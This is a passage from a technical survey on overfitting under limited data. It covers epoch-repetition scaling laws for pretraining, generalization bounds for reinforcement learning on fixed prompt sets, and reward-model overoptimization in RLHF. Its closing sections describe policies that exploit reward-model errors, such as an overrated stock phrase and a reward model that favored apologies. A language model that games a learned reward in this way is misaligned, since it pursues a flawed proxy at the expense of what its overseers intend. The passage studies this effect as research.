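| Unlimited number of tuned 300-million-parameter models | 3.27 | Extrapolated |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 | Extrapolated twice |

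Kim and colleagues estimate that the usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach a loss of 3.17. Part of this estimate is secure, since 5.17 times 200 million tokens is about a billion, and they had trained the usual recipe on up to 1.6 billion. But no run reached 3.17. The best measured results correspond to factors of 2.09 for one model with 1.4 billion parameters and 3.75 for five such models averaged. The 5.17 also depends on how weak the usual recipe is. Regularization alone accounts for an estimated factor of 2.29, and averaging for a further factor of 2.26.

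An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one model. Kim and colleagues therefore had the ensemble generate text and trained a new 300-million-parameter model on this text and the original tokens. Its loss was 3.36, which keeps 83% of the ensemble's improvement. Even text generated by a single model helped a new model of the same size, which reached a loss of about 3.43. The generated text contains no information about P that was not in the 200 million tokens, so the earlier models had not learned everything they could from those tokens.

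They also continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical text. Eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on the full 73 billion. However, the full-data model used the original training settings. Reducing the batch size alone raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, so a tuned run on all 73 billion might also have scored higher. Extra weight decay did not help here.

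### A separate penalty for repetition

Lovelace and colleagues let repeated tokens count in full and add the harm as a separate term:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P·R·(N/U).

Here P is a fitted coefficient, not the intended distribution. The penalty grows with each repeat, and it grows faster for models that have many parameters per unique token. For 500 million parameters and 200 million tokens, N/U is 2.5. With their estimate of P = 0.023, each repeat adds 0.058 to the loss:

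| Epochs | Data term | Penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.06 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 1.29 |

The best choice is about five epochs. In a more flexible version of the law, with four fitted constants, the penalty grows as R^1.68, so doubling the number of repeats roughly triples the penalty.

The fit used models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, and up to 16 epochs. With only one new constant, the penalty explained 95% of the variance in loss among the runs with repeated text, while the effective-data formula explained 58%. On Muennighoff and colleagues' own runs, the penalty explained 94% and the formula 84%.

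A law that fits existing runs well may still be a poor guide to choosing new ones, so Lovelace and colleagues also trained the configuration that each law predicted would be best. The next table gives results for 500 million unique tokens and two compute budgets, measured in arithmetic operations. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so lower is better.

| Law | 10¹⁹ operations | Perplexity | 2×10¹⁹ operations | Perplexity |
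|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 390 million parameters, 8 epochs | 18.95 | 700 million parameters, 10 epochs | 20.44 |
| Effective data and parameters | 550 million, 6 epochs | 18.65 | 950 million, 7 epochs | 19.34 |
| Additive penalty (four constants) | 700 million, 5 epochs | 18.48 | 2.2 billion, 3 epochs | 17.73 |

At the lower budget, the runs chosen using the three laws perform similarly. At the higher budget, the runs chosen using the first two laws did worse than those chosen using the same laws at half the compute, because they trained for more epochs. The best model had 2.2 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as the largest model used to fit the law, so the law held somewhat outside the range of model sizes it was fitted to.

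Muennighoff and colleagues had advised the opposite, to spend extra compute on more epochs before more parameters. Lovelace and colleagues traced the difference to the constants of the underlying Chinchilla law, which the 2023 paper had fitted to data from another team's runs. With those constants, the law explained only 71% of the variance in the 2023 paper's own single-pass runs. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted the constants, the law explained 99%, and the 2023 formula then also implied using larger models.

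The coefficient P also measures how well a training recipe tolerates repetition. Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P by about 70%, from 0.023 to 0.007. With 250 million unique tokens and 10¹⁹ operations, the best configuration under strong weight decay reached a perplexity of 20.34, compared with 23.13 under the usual setting. With plenty of fresh text, however, strong weight decay raised the loss at every compute budget. A weight decay of 3.0 cut P by a factor of 29 but raised the estimated floor E from 1.84 to 2.79. The best weight decay therefore increases as text becomes scarcer relative to compute.

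### Masking part of the input

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, looked for a remedy that works on top of strong weight decay. They took the idea from diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly masked tokens. Earlier studies had found that diffusion models overfit less on repeated text than ordinary language models, but those studies used a weight decay of 0.1 for both. Xu and colleagues reproduced the result at 257 million parameters, with a loss of 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the ordinary one. With strong weight decay, the losses fell to 3.48 and 3.42 respectively, though they are only roughly comparable because the diffusion figure is an upper limit on the true loss. Most of the reported advantage had come from regularizing the ordinary model too little.

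Masking still helped a little. Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models to predict the next token both from the original text and from a copy with random tokens masked. A model can memorize a passage by using a rare detail, such as an unusual name, to predict what comes next. Masking sometimes hides that detail, so the model has to rely on patterns that also occur elsewhere. With 100 million unique tokens and 1.4 billion parameters, masking lowered the average loss over five seeds from 3.347 to 3.317. For 200 to 400 million tokens, they estimate that masking helps as much as training on about 1.3 times as much text, though they extrapolated this figure to infinitely large models. Masking also requires a second forward pass for each batch.

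They also proposed a law of their own, SoftQ, for the lowest loss that tuning can reach with N parameters and U unique tokens:

L(N, U) = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ).

Under the Chinchilla law, going from 100 to 400 million tokens lowers the loss by the same amount for every model size. In the experiments, larger models gained more from the extra text, as one would expect if small models cannot make use of it. SoftQ allows for this by combining the effects of limited model size and limited data in one term. Fitted to runs with up to 300 million tokens, it predicted the losses at 400 million with a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla law. SoftQ doesn't estimate how much a repeated token is worth, because the number of epochs is one of the settings already tuned.

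### Disagreement about what a repeated token is worth

Two papers from the second half of 2026 estimate this value and find opposite trends. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) keeps the effective-data formula but lets c vary. In its fit, c falls as either model size or the number of unique tokens per parameter increases, so repetition becomes less useful.

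Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of a repeated token more directly. They trained each model size on different amounts of fresh text and looked up how much fresh text would have matched the loss of a run with repeats. If four epochs on 1 billion tokens are as good as one pass over 3.4 billion, the 3 billion repeated tokens have replaced 2.4 billion fresh ones, so each is worth 0.8 of a fresh token. Tokens in a second epoch were worth between 0.87 and 1.02. With more epochs, the value depended on the total number of training tokens per parameter, including repeats. The average value fell to one half after four to five epochs at up to 20 tokens per parameter, but only after about ten epochs at 300.

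The difference is largest for heavy repetition. For eight epochs, the next table compares Qin and colleagues' formula, evaluated for 361 million parameters, with Chai and Xiong's average over models of up to that size:

| Training tokens per parameter, repeats included | Value by Qin and colleagues' formula | Value measured by Chai and Xiong |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 0.85 | zero or below |
| 300 | about 0.45 | about 0.65 |

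Some of this probably comes from weight decay, which Qin and colleagues tuned and Chai and Xiong did not use. Chai and Xiong's models therefore had little protection against overfitting when text was scarcest. The method also matters. In an effective-data formula, repeated tokens count for zero or more, so the formula can't predict a higher loss than one pass over the same text would give. But about a quarter of the runs that Chai and Xiong could check ended with a higher loss. Small errors in a fitted loss curve also become large errors in the estimated amount of data. Qin and colleagues' formula misses the loss of repeated runs by about 3.5% on average. For a model with 600 million parameters and 12 billion fresh tokens, that is an error of about 0.1 in the loss, and by the same formula, lowering the loss by that much would take about 40% more data.

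Chai and Xiong's trend is therefore better supported, at least for training without weight decay. It also agrees in direction with the theory for linear regression, where larger datasets tolerate more repetition. Nobody has repeated their direct measurement with tuned weight decay.

Chai and Xiong found that the extra loss compared with fresh text depends almost entirely on R·N/U, the same quantity as in Lovelace and colleagues' penalty. This helps resolve another apparent disagreement, over whether larger models tolerate less repetition. If U stays fixed, they should. With a billion unique tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. If the text grows in proportion to the model, N/U stays the same, and on web text the best number stayed near four at every size from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

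The two teams still differ on how to use a large compute budget. For 500 million unique tokens, Chai and Xiong's fitted loss is lowest at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, and beyond that point more parameters or more epochs raise the loss. Yet Lovelace and colleagues got their best result on that much text, a perplexity of 16.63, from a model with 2.5 billion parameters. That run used strong weight decay and about 0.8 training tokens per parameter, while Chai and Xiong's grid went no lower than 5. Their optimum of 164 million parameters is therefore not a general limit on useful model size.

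### The order and kind of repeated text

Results can differ widely depending on the order in which text is repeated, even with the same model size, text and number of epochs. Chai and Xiong split a billion tokens into blocks and either went through all the blocks once per epoch or repeated each block several times before moving on. Repeating the blocks consecutively raised the loss on new text by up to 0.46 bits per byte. (Measuring loss per byte allows comparison between different ways of dividing text into tokens.) It also nearly removed the generalization gap, the difference between the loss on new text and on text already used in training, so a developer who watched only that gap would have preferred the worse model.

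Concentrating the repeats on fewer passages also does harm. In one comparison, seeing a third of the training budget's tokens four times each was slightly worse than seeing half of them twice, although the number of extra readings was the same. According to Chai and Xiong, *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) repeats a tenth of the training tokens up to 20,000 times and finds the most damage at an intermediate number of repeats.

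The effect of repetition also depends on the kind of text. Chai and Xiong trained small models separately on seven sources for 16 epochs. On program code, the loss ended 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while on books it never rose. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that repeated mathematical text can largely replace new mathematical text, but repeating Wikipedia text more than twice substantially raises the loss. It concludes that no single number of epochs is safe for every domain.

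Splitting the same text into different tokens on each pass works like data augmentation for images. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, it lowered the loss by 0.154 bits per byte at 16 epochs but raised it by 0.021 in a single pass. Qin and colleagues instead had another language model paraphrase the text. This helped more than repetition for models below about 50 million parameters and less for those above about 190 million. Paraphrasing also tests more than reuse, because the paraphrasing model had learned from text outside the sample.

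### The distance to frontier models

All these experiments are tiny compared with the training of frontier models. The largest model that any of these teams has trained from scratch since 2025 to test its law had 5 billion parameters, and the test that favored the additive penalty used 2×10¹⁹ operations. Chinchilla, a model from 2022, has 70 billion parameters. Training it at the 20 tokens per parameter that the Chinchilla law recommends takes about 6×10²³ operations, or 30,000 times as many as that test.

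Any advice for large models is therefore an extrapolation. Qin and colleagues, for example, conclude that four epochs is the right number only for models of around 3 billion parameters with about 20 unique tokens per parameter, but their largest model had 600 million parameters. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla law's predictions got worse the further a run's compute exceeded that of the runs used to fit the law. Laws that fit small runs well can also disagree about the loss with unlimited text and parameters. Xu and colleagues' fit gives 0.31, while the fits of Kim and colleagues give between 1.89 and 1.96.

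## Reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts

After pretraining, developers often train a language model by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several answers to a prompt, such as a mathematics problem. A program checks each answer and returns a reward, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the optimizer makes rewarded answers more likely. The model can write new answers every time a prompt comes up, but the prompts come from a fixed list, and training can fit chance features of that list that the intended distribution of prompts doesn't share.

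Let P be the distribution of all prompts of the intended kind, and let r̄(x; h) be the average reward of model h over its possible answers to prompt x. The intended objective is R(h) = E_P[r̄(x; h)], while training on n prompts maximizes (1/n) Σᵢ r̄(xᵢ; h). High reward corresponds to low risk, so overfitting here means the training average exceeds R(h).

### Training on a limited number of game levels

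Earlier experiments with video games show how large this effect can be. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built CoinRun, a game in which a program generates each level from a random seed and the agent's only reward is for reaching a coin at the far end. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one on an unlimited supply, each for 256 million time steps. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by a three-layer network and by a deeper one.

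| Training levels | Three layers, training levels | Three layers, new levels | Deeper, training levels | Deeper, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The agent with unlimited levels played about 2 million of them, so an agent with 100 levels played each one roughly 20,000 times. As with the image classifiers, the last row compares training on a fixed set with training on fresh data. With 100 levels, the three-layer network has a gap of 33 points, but its success rate on new levels is only 23 points lower than that of the same network trained on fresh levels, because that network also fails some new levels.

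The number of levels needed depends on the game. In randomly generated mazes, the deeper network with an added memory component still had a gap of more than 5 points with 32,000 levels, and the gap disappeared only at 128,000. In a harder version of CoinRun with many coins per level, the training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 15.2 with 409,600. The later rise differs from supervised learning, where a larger sample usually makes the training score worse. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the easier levels in a large set teach skills that also help on the harder ones.

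Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the experiment to 16 games and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, where agents had to complete each level to reach the next. Most agents became competent at the first several levels, but their performance on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

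### Error from the prompts and error from the answers

A language model adds a second source of error, because its answers are random. Nobody can compute r̄(xᵢ; h) exactly, so one samples k answers to each prompt and averages their rewards to get an estimate R̂(h). Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, split the total error into two parts:

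R(h) − R̂(h) = [R(h) − (1/n) Σᵢ r̄(xᵢ; h)] + [(1/n) Σᵢ r̄(xᵢ; h) − R̂(h)].

The left bracket is the error from having finitely many prompts, and the right bracket is the error from having finitely many answers. For a model fixed in advance, the variance of R̂(h) is

(1/n) · [variance of r̄ between prompts + (average variance of the reward within a prompt)/k].

Suppose a model is right half the time overall, and we test it on 100 prompts. If it always solves half of all prompts and never solves the others, the standard deviation of R̂(h) is 5 percentage points however many answers we sample per prompt. If it solves every prompt half the time, the standard deviation is also 5 points with one answer per prompt, but it falls to about 0.6 points with 64 answers per prompt.

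Sampling more answers reduces the right bracket, and the model can generate any number of them given enough compute. It does not reduce the left bracket, because even a thousand answers to a listed prompt give no information about how the model would do on an unlisted one.

### Moving the randomness outside the model

The Occam bound compares all candidates on the same examples. In RLVR, different weight updates produce different answers, so the candidates seem to have no common sample. Zhu and colleagues address this with a reparameterization called the Gumbel-max trick.

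At each step, a language model computes a score ℓ_v for every token v and picks v with probability proportional to exp(ℓ_v/τ), where the temperature τ sets how random the choice is. Drawing a separate noise value ξ_v for each token from the Gumbel distribution and choosing the token with the highest ℓ_v/τ + ξ_v gives the same probabilities.

To see why, write ξ_v = −ln T_v, where T_v is an exponentially distributed waiting time with mean 1. The chosen token is then the one with the smallest T_v/exp(ℓ_v/τ). These ratios are waiting times for events with rates exp(ℓ_v/τ). The probability that a particular event happens first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the probability the model gave the token.

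Suppose a model gives two words probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the noise values are 0.1 and 1.2. With τ = 1, the totals are ln 0.8 + 0.1 = −0.12 and ln 0.2 + 1.2 = −0.41, so the model outputs the first word. For another model that gives each word 50%, the same noise gives totals of −0.59 and 0.51, so that model outputs the second word. Each model's answer is now a fixed function of the prompt and the noise, and the noise has the same distribution for every model. A prompt together with its noise can therefore serve as an ordinary training example.

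The method also works when the model exchanges several messages with a database or a program, as long as the same request always gets the same response. If the responses are random, one can add that randomness to the noise. The theory does not cover tools whose behavior changes over time, such as live web services.

### The bound

The proof gives half of the permitted failure probability δ to each kind of error. In both halves, an update that takes C bits to describe gets a share of about 2^(−C), as in the Occam bound. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to n independent prompts in one half and to nk independent rewards in the other. For rewards between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every update h satisfies

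R(h) ≥ R̂(h) − (1 + 1/√k) · √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ))/(2n)).

The term 2 ln C accounts for marking where the description ends. With 10,000 prompts, δ = 0.05 and a very large number k of answers per prompt, the penalty is about 0.13 for an update of 500 bits. It reaches 1 at about 28,800 bits, or 3.6 kilobytes. For a million bits it is 5.9, so the bound is vacuous. Compared with the limit for large k, the penalty is twice as large with one answer per prompt and 12.5% larger with 64.

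The part of the penalty due to sampled answers does not depend on C if one samples the k answers after training. The update then cannot depend on those answers, so Hoeffding's inequality limits this error to √(ln(2/δ)/(2nk)). With 500 bits, 10,000 prompts and one answer per prompt, this reduces the total penalty from 0.27 to 0.15. The proof also does not need the Gumbel-max trick, because r̄(x; h) is already a fixed function of the prompt.

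### Compressing an update into a few thousand bits

Zhu and colleagues started from Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters. The bound treats this model as given, so C counts only the bits needed to describe the change that training makes to it. Even so, a standard RLVR update takes tens of millions of bits to describe. They reduced this number in three stages.

1. They trained a teacher with RLVR, using LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights fixed and adds a trainable correction of limited rank to each weight matrix. The teacher's size does not matter for the bound, which depends on the final update and not on how anyone found it.
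2. They trained a much smaller update, the student, to imitate the teacher. The student writes its own answers and the teacher scores every token, which gives more detailed feedback than a single reward per answer. The student uses a method called TinyLoRA, with 16 trainable numbers in each of 249 weight matrices, or 3,984 in all. Fixed random matrices, which cost no bits, turn these numbers into changes to the weights.
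3. They rounded each number to one of five values. Storing the five values takes 80 bits, and 4 more bits record that they chose five values out of ten options they had tried. If some values are much more common than others, a suitable code needs fewer bits per number. For programming, more than 80% of the numbers were rounded to the same value near zero, and the code used only 0.84 bits per number.

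They applied this to four domains. The last column of the table is the penalty from their formula, with δ = 0.05 and 64 answers per prompt. It includes an extra 2.2 points because they estimated the reward on only 4,096 prompts from each list.

| Domain | Prompts | Bits in the update | Penalty in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
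| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

These figures agree with the reported results, in which the guaranteed accuracy is 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy. The guarantees are 9 to 51 points above the base model's accuracy. The base model solved only about 5% of the database tasks, which left a lot of room for improvement. Compression reduced the students' accuracy to between 84% and 97% of their teachers' accuracy. Training the small update directly with RLVR, without a teacher, lowered the guarantee by 15% on average.

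### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to the compressed student, not the more accurate teacher, and only for new prompts from the same distribution as the list. What counts as the same distribution can be unclear. For example, the 2.5 million database questions cover only 16,583 databases, about 150 questions each. If the intended use includes new databases, these questions are not independent draws from P, and the bound does not apply as stated.

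The proof also requires that the base model not depend on the training prompts. These prompts all came from datasets that predate Qwen3.5-4B, and most or all of them are public, so the model's pretraining data may have included some of the prompts and their answers. Accuracy could then be higher on the training prompts than on new ones for a reason that the penalty does not cover.

According to the paper's settings, each run used only 12,800 prompts (200 steps with 64 prompts per step), less than 3% of the mathematics list. The bound remains valid because it holds for every possible update on the full list, but the student's accuracy on a random selection from the list is nearly the same as its accuracy on fresh data. With 4,096 unused prompts as a test set, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of 1.9 points with no penalty for the size of the update, compared with 6 to 11 points from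 the compression bound.

The experiments therefore do not show that the bound is useful when prompts are scarce and training repeats them many times. With 10,000 prompts, updates of the same sizes would have penalties of about 35 to 53 points even with unlimited sampled answers. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, acknowledge a similar limitation of their bound, which depends on the number of internal features a model uses. They say that a plain Hoeffding bound on the finished model would be tighter, and justify theirs as a way to link generalization to the model's structure.

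Zhu and colleagues do use a separate labeled sample to bound accuracy on a different distribution of prompts. The update did not depend on this sample, so the bound does not include C. They tested each student on the other three domains, and the guaranteed accuracy was above the base model's in nine of the twelve cases. The largest improvement was 25.9 points, for the mathematics student on general knowledge. Part of this may come from the answer format, because both domains require the final answer in a box, which the mathematics student had practiced.

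### Compression bounds for pretraining

Pretraining is harder to bound because the description of the network has to include nearly everything it has learned. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) obtained the first informative bounds for pretraining. They started from random weights, which a decoder can regenerate from a seed, and trained a compressed correction to them.

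Two features of language modeling stood in the way. Neighboring tokens are not independent, so they counted each document as one example and used its average loss per token. The loss is also unbounded, since a model can give the actual next token a probability close to zero. They therefore mixed the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution over the V tokens in the vocabulary:

p′(token) = (1 − α)p(token) + α/V.

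No token now has a probability below α/V, so the loss is at most log₂(V/α) bits. For GPT-2, a 2019 language model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and α = 0.1, the maximum is about 19 bits. A larger α lowers the maximum but makes the predictions worse. One can tune α after training as long as C includes the bits that record the chosen value.

For the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, the results in bits per token were:

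| Model | Loss on new text | Guaranteed upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed | 10.53 | 12.12 |
| Original | 4.35 | 70.76 |
| Random guessing | 15.62 | 15.62 |

The compressed model's error in predicting the next token is guaranteed to be at most 96.4%, which is informative because guessing has an error of 99.99%. But the model is so much worse than the original that it often writes ungrammatical text. The students in the RLVR experiments lost far less through compression, because the base model already contained most of what they needed.

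Lotfi and colleagues also conclude that larger models have better bounds, but their evidence is weak. The bound was 12.12 bits for 124 million parameters, 11.96 for 354 million, 12.10 for 773 million and 12.01 for 849 million, and the bounds on classification error showed no consistent improvement. Shuffling the tokens within each training sequence had a clearer effect. It worsened the bounds and made the one on next-token error vacuous, which shows that the bounds depend on structure in the text.

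Counting documents as data points ignores most of the data, since a training set contains far more tokens than documents. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens instead. Their proof uses martingales, a tool for sequences in which each outcome may depend on earlier ones, to compare each token's loss with the expected loss given the preceding text. With so many more data points, they needed less compression to obtain informative bounds, even for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which writes good text. However, these bounds concern other possible continuations of the training text, which is a weaker guarantee than one about new documents.

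*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) finds that such bounds improve as models grow, if developers increase the number of tokens in proportion to the number of parameters, as the Chinchilla law recommends. The number of parameters per token then stays roughly constant, so a larger model does not have a larger description relative to its data. The variance of the loss between tokens and the extra loss from rounding the weights, which also enter the bound, both fall as models grow.

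### Choosing a prompt instead of changing the weights

A developer can also leave the weights alone and search for a better instruction to put in front of each input. The hypothesis is then a short piece of text, which can be encoded using a language model. An instruction that the model assigns probability q takes −log₂ q bits, so natural wording takes fewer bits. According to *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025), Akinwande and colleagues used this idea in 2023 to get bounds within a few points of the true error, but only with plenty of data.

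Madras and colleagues worked with at most 160 labeled examples per instruction. Their task was to classify online comments as hate speech or not, using Gemini 2.0 Flash. They shortened the code by first telling the language model that the text to come would be an instruction for detecting hate speech. An automatic search then minimized either the training error or the bound itself, at 90% confidence:

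| What the search minimized | Bits | Training error | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training error | 120 | 8.7% | 14.1% | 163% |
| Bound | 25 | 13.1% | 11.2% | 46.8% |

Searching for the lowest training error produced a long instruction that listed race, religion and other characteristics. Searching for the lowest bound produced "Is this hate speech?", which did worse on the training examples but better on the test. Choosing instructions by the bound is a form of structural risk minimization, although one comparison on one task is not enough evidence that it works in general.

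The bound of 46.8% is only slightly better than guessing and more than four times the test error. The bound in the first row is vacuous partly because the search tested that instruction on fewer examples. If both instructions had been scored on 160 examples with the same training errors, the first bound would be 95.3%. Testing the finished instruction on another 160 labeled comments would give a margin of only 8.5 points at the same confidence.

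## A reward model learned from a limited number of comparisons

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but not whether a summary is good. For tasks like summarization, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from a language model, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to score any answer. The optimizer then makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the earlier cases, the loss or reward was given and only the examples were limited. In RLHF, the reward is itself estimated from a limited number of comparisons, so the optimizer can favor answers that the reward model scores too highly.

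### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Let r(x, y) be the true reward of answer y to prompt x. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes that a rater prefers y to y′ with probability

Pr(y preferred to y′) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))).

With equal rewards this is 50%, and with a difference of 1 it is 73%. The estimated reward r̂ maximizes the likelihood of the n recorded choices, so it minimizes

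(1/n) Σᵢ ln(1 + exp(−(r̂(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − r̂(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)))),

where y⁺ is the preferred answer in each pair. This is ERM with a logistic loss.

Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B 60% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.41. If A happens to win 14 of 20 comparisons, the estimate is ln(14/6), or 0.85. If A wins the only comparison, the likelihood keeps rising as the difference grows, so the estimate is as large as the class of reward functions permits.

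More comparisons reduce the error. For a class of N reward functions that includes the true one, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) bounds the squared error in the estimated reward differences, summed over the n compared pairs, by a constant times ln(N/δ). The bound on the average squared error therefore falls as 1/n. But this average covers only the pairs that raters compared, and the optimizer may favor responses outside those pairs.

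### Choosing the best of k answers

A policy is a rule for choosing answers, here a language model with its probabilities. The simplest way to optimize against a reward model leaves the language model alone: draw k answers from it and keep the one with the highest r̂. Suppose true rewards have a standard normal distribution, and the estimate adds independent normal noise with the same variance. As in Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy, only part of an answer's estimated advantage should then count. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give that part as the share of the variance that comes from the true rewards, which is one half here:

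| k | Divergence from the starting policy | Estimated reward of the chosen answer | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

This is the optimizer's curse. With noise of this kind, the policy's true reward rises with k but falls further short of the estimate.

The divergence in the table is KL(best-of-k‖starting policy) = ln k − (k−1)/k. To derive it, let u be the share of the starting policy's answers that score below a given answer. For a random answer, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of k, its density is k·u^(k−1), so the divergence is the average of ln(k·u^(k−1)) under that density. The average of ln u is −1/k, which gives the formula. If the same answer can come up twice, the formula is only an upper bound, which is how *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*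 (2024) lists it. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows examples in which the true divergence levels off as k increases while the formula keeps growing. With two equally likely answers, for instance, the true divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69.

### From sampling error to a real shift

The answers that a policy selects also differ from the ones that raters compared. The best of 1,000 answers by estimated reward is almost always in the top 1%, but only about 1% of the compared answers are. The reward model therefore has little training data on the kind of answers that the policy selects.

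Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a certain stock phrase, and these answers are poor, with a true reward of −2. A set of 500 comparisons contains 1,000 answers, so there is a 37% chance that none contains the phrase. Suppose none does, and the reward model extrapolates badly, giving answers with the phrase a reward of 5 while scoring all others perfectly. The true reward of best-of-k is then 1.50 with k = 10 and 2.08 with k = 100, but −0.07 with k = 1,000, because 63% of the time at least one of the thousand answers contains the phrase. With 5,000 comparisons, the phrase would almost certainly have appeared in the data.

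*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a real case of a reward model that inadvertently learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Reinforcement learning can go further than best-of-k because it can make the policy frequently write answers that it would almost never have written at the start.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares this change in the reward model's inputs to covariate shift. Unlike ordinary covariate shift, it depends on the training sample, because the policy moves towards whatever r̂ overrates. The finite-sample error thus causes a real distribution shift, which makes r̂ less accurate.

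### Experiments with a "gold" reward

Measuring this with people would take a great many ratings. Gao and colleagues therefore let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the raters and treated its scores, the gold reward, as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then optimized against these and measured the gold reward. With d as the square root of the divergence from the starting policy, two curves fitted the results:

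Best-of-k: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d).

Both curves rise and then fall, and the best-of-k curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Researchers call the decline overoptimization. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-k curve using values of k up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to k = 60,000. They attribute the decline mainly to the policy leaving the distribution of the compared answers, since well-behaved noise alone would not produce it.

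With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, though α and β did not follow a clean law. The limit was the amount of distinct data rather than the amount of training, since training for four epochs instead of one on the same comparisons did not change the gold reward, while one epoch on four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

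Some later methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods also overoptimize and that the reinforcement-learning curve fits their results too.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for the missing law in the number of comparisons. In their model, rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers suits a given prompt. They prove that no policy can gain more than

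σ√(2 min{KL, ln(1 + 2pn)})

over the starting policy. The second limit arises because n comparisons involve at most 2n answers, of which about 2pn suit the prompt. The data contain no information about the rest, so the policy can do no better than to pick the best of those 2pn. It follows that the useful amount of divergence grows only with the logarithm of n.

They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they found the k up to 8,192 with the highest gold reward on 128 new prompts. For the smallest model, a straight line in √(ln n) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak reward, compared with 80.3% for √n and 57.1% for n. If the fit continues to hold, another 500-fold increase in comparisons would raise the peak about three quarters as much as the increase from 600 to 300,000 did.

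The evidence for slow growth is strong, but its exact form is less certain. For the smallest model, ln n fitted almost as well (99.0%), and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The number of comparisons also rose with the number of prompts, from two to 1,000, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The theory, taken literally, predicts no gain on answers that nobody compared, but the experiment tested only such answers. Real reward models generalize from compared answers to similar ones, which the theory represents only crudely through p.

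### Low error and high regret

A policy's regret is the highest attainable expected true reward minus the policy's own. Low training error does not guarantee low regret, as the subtitle of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) states. In the stock-phrase example, the reward model is wrong by 7 on one answer in 1,000, so its average error on the starting policy's answers is only 0.007, yet the policy that maximizes r̂ always uses the phrase.

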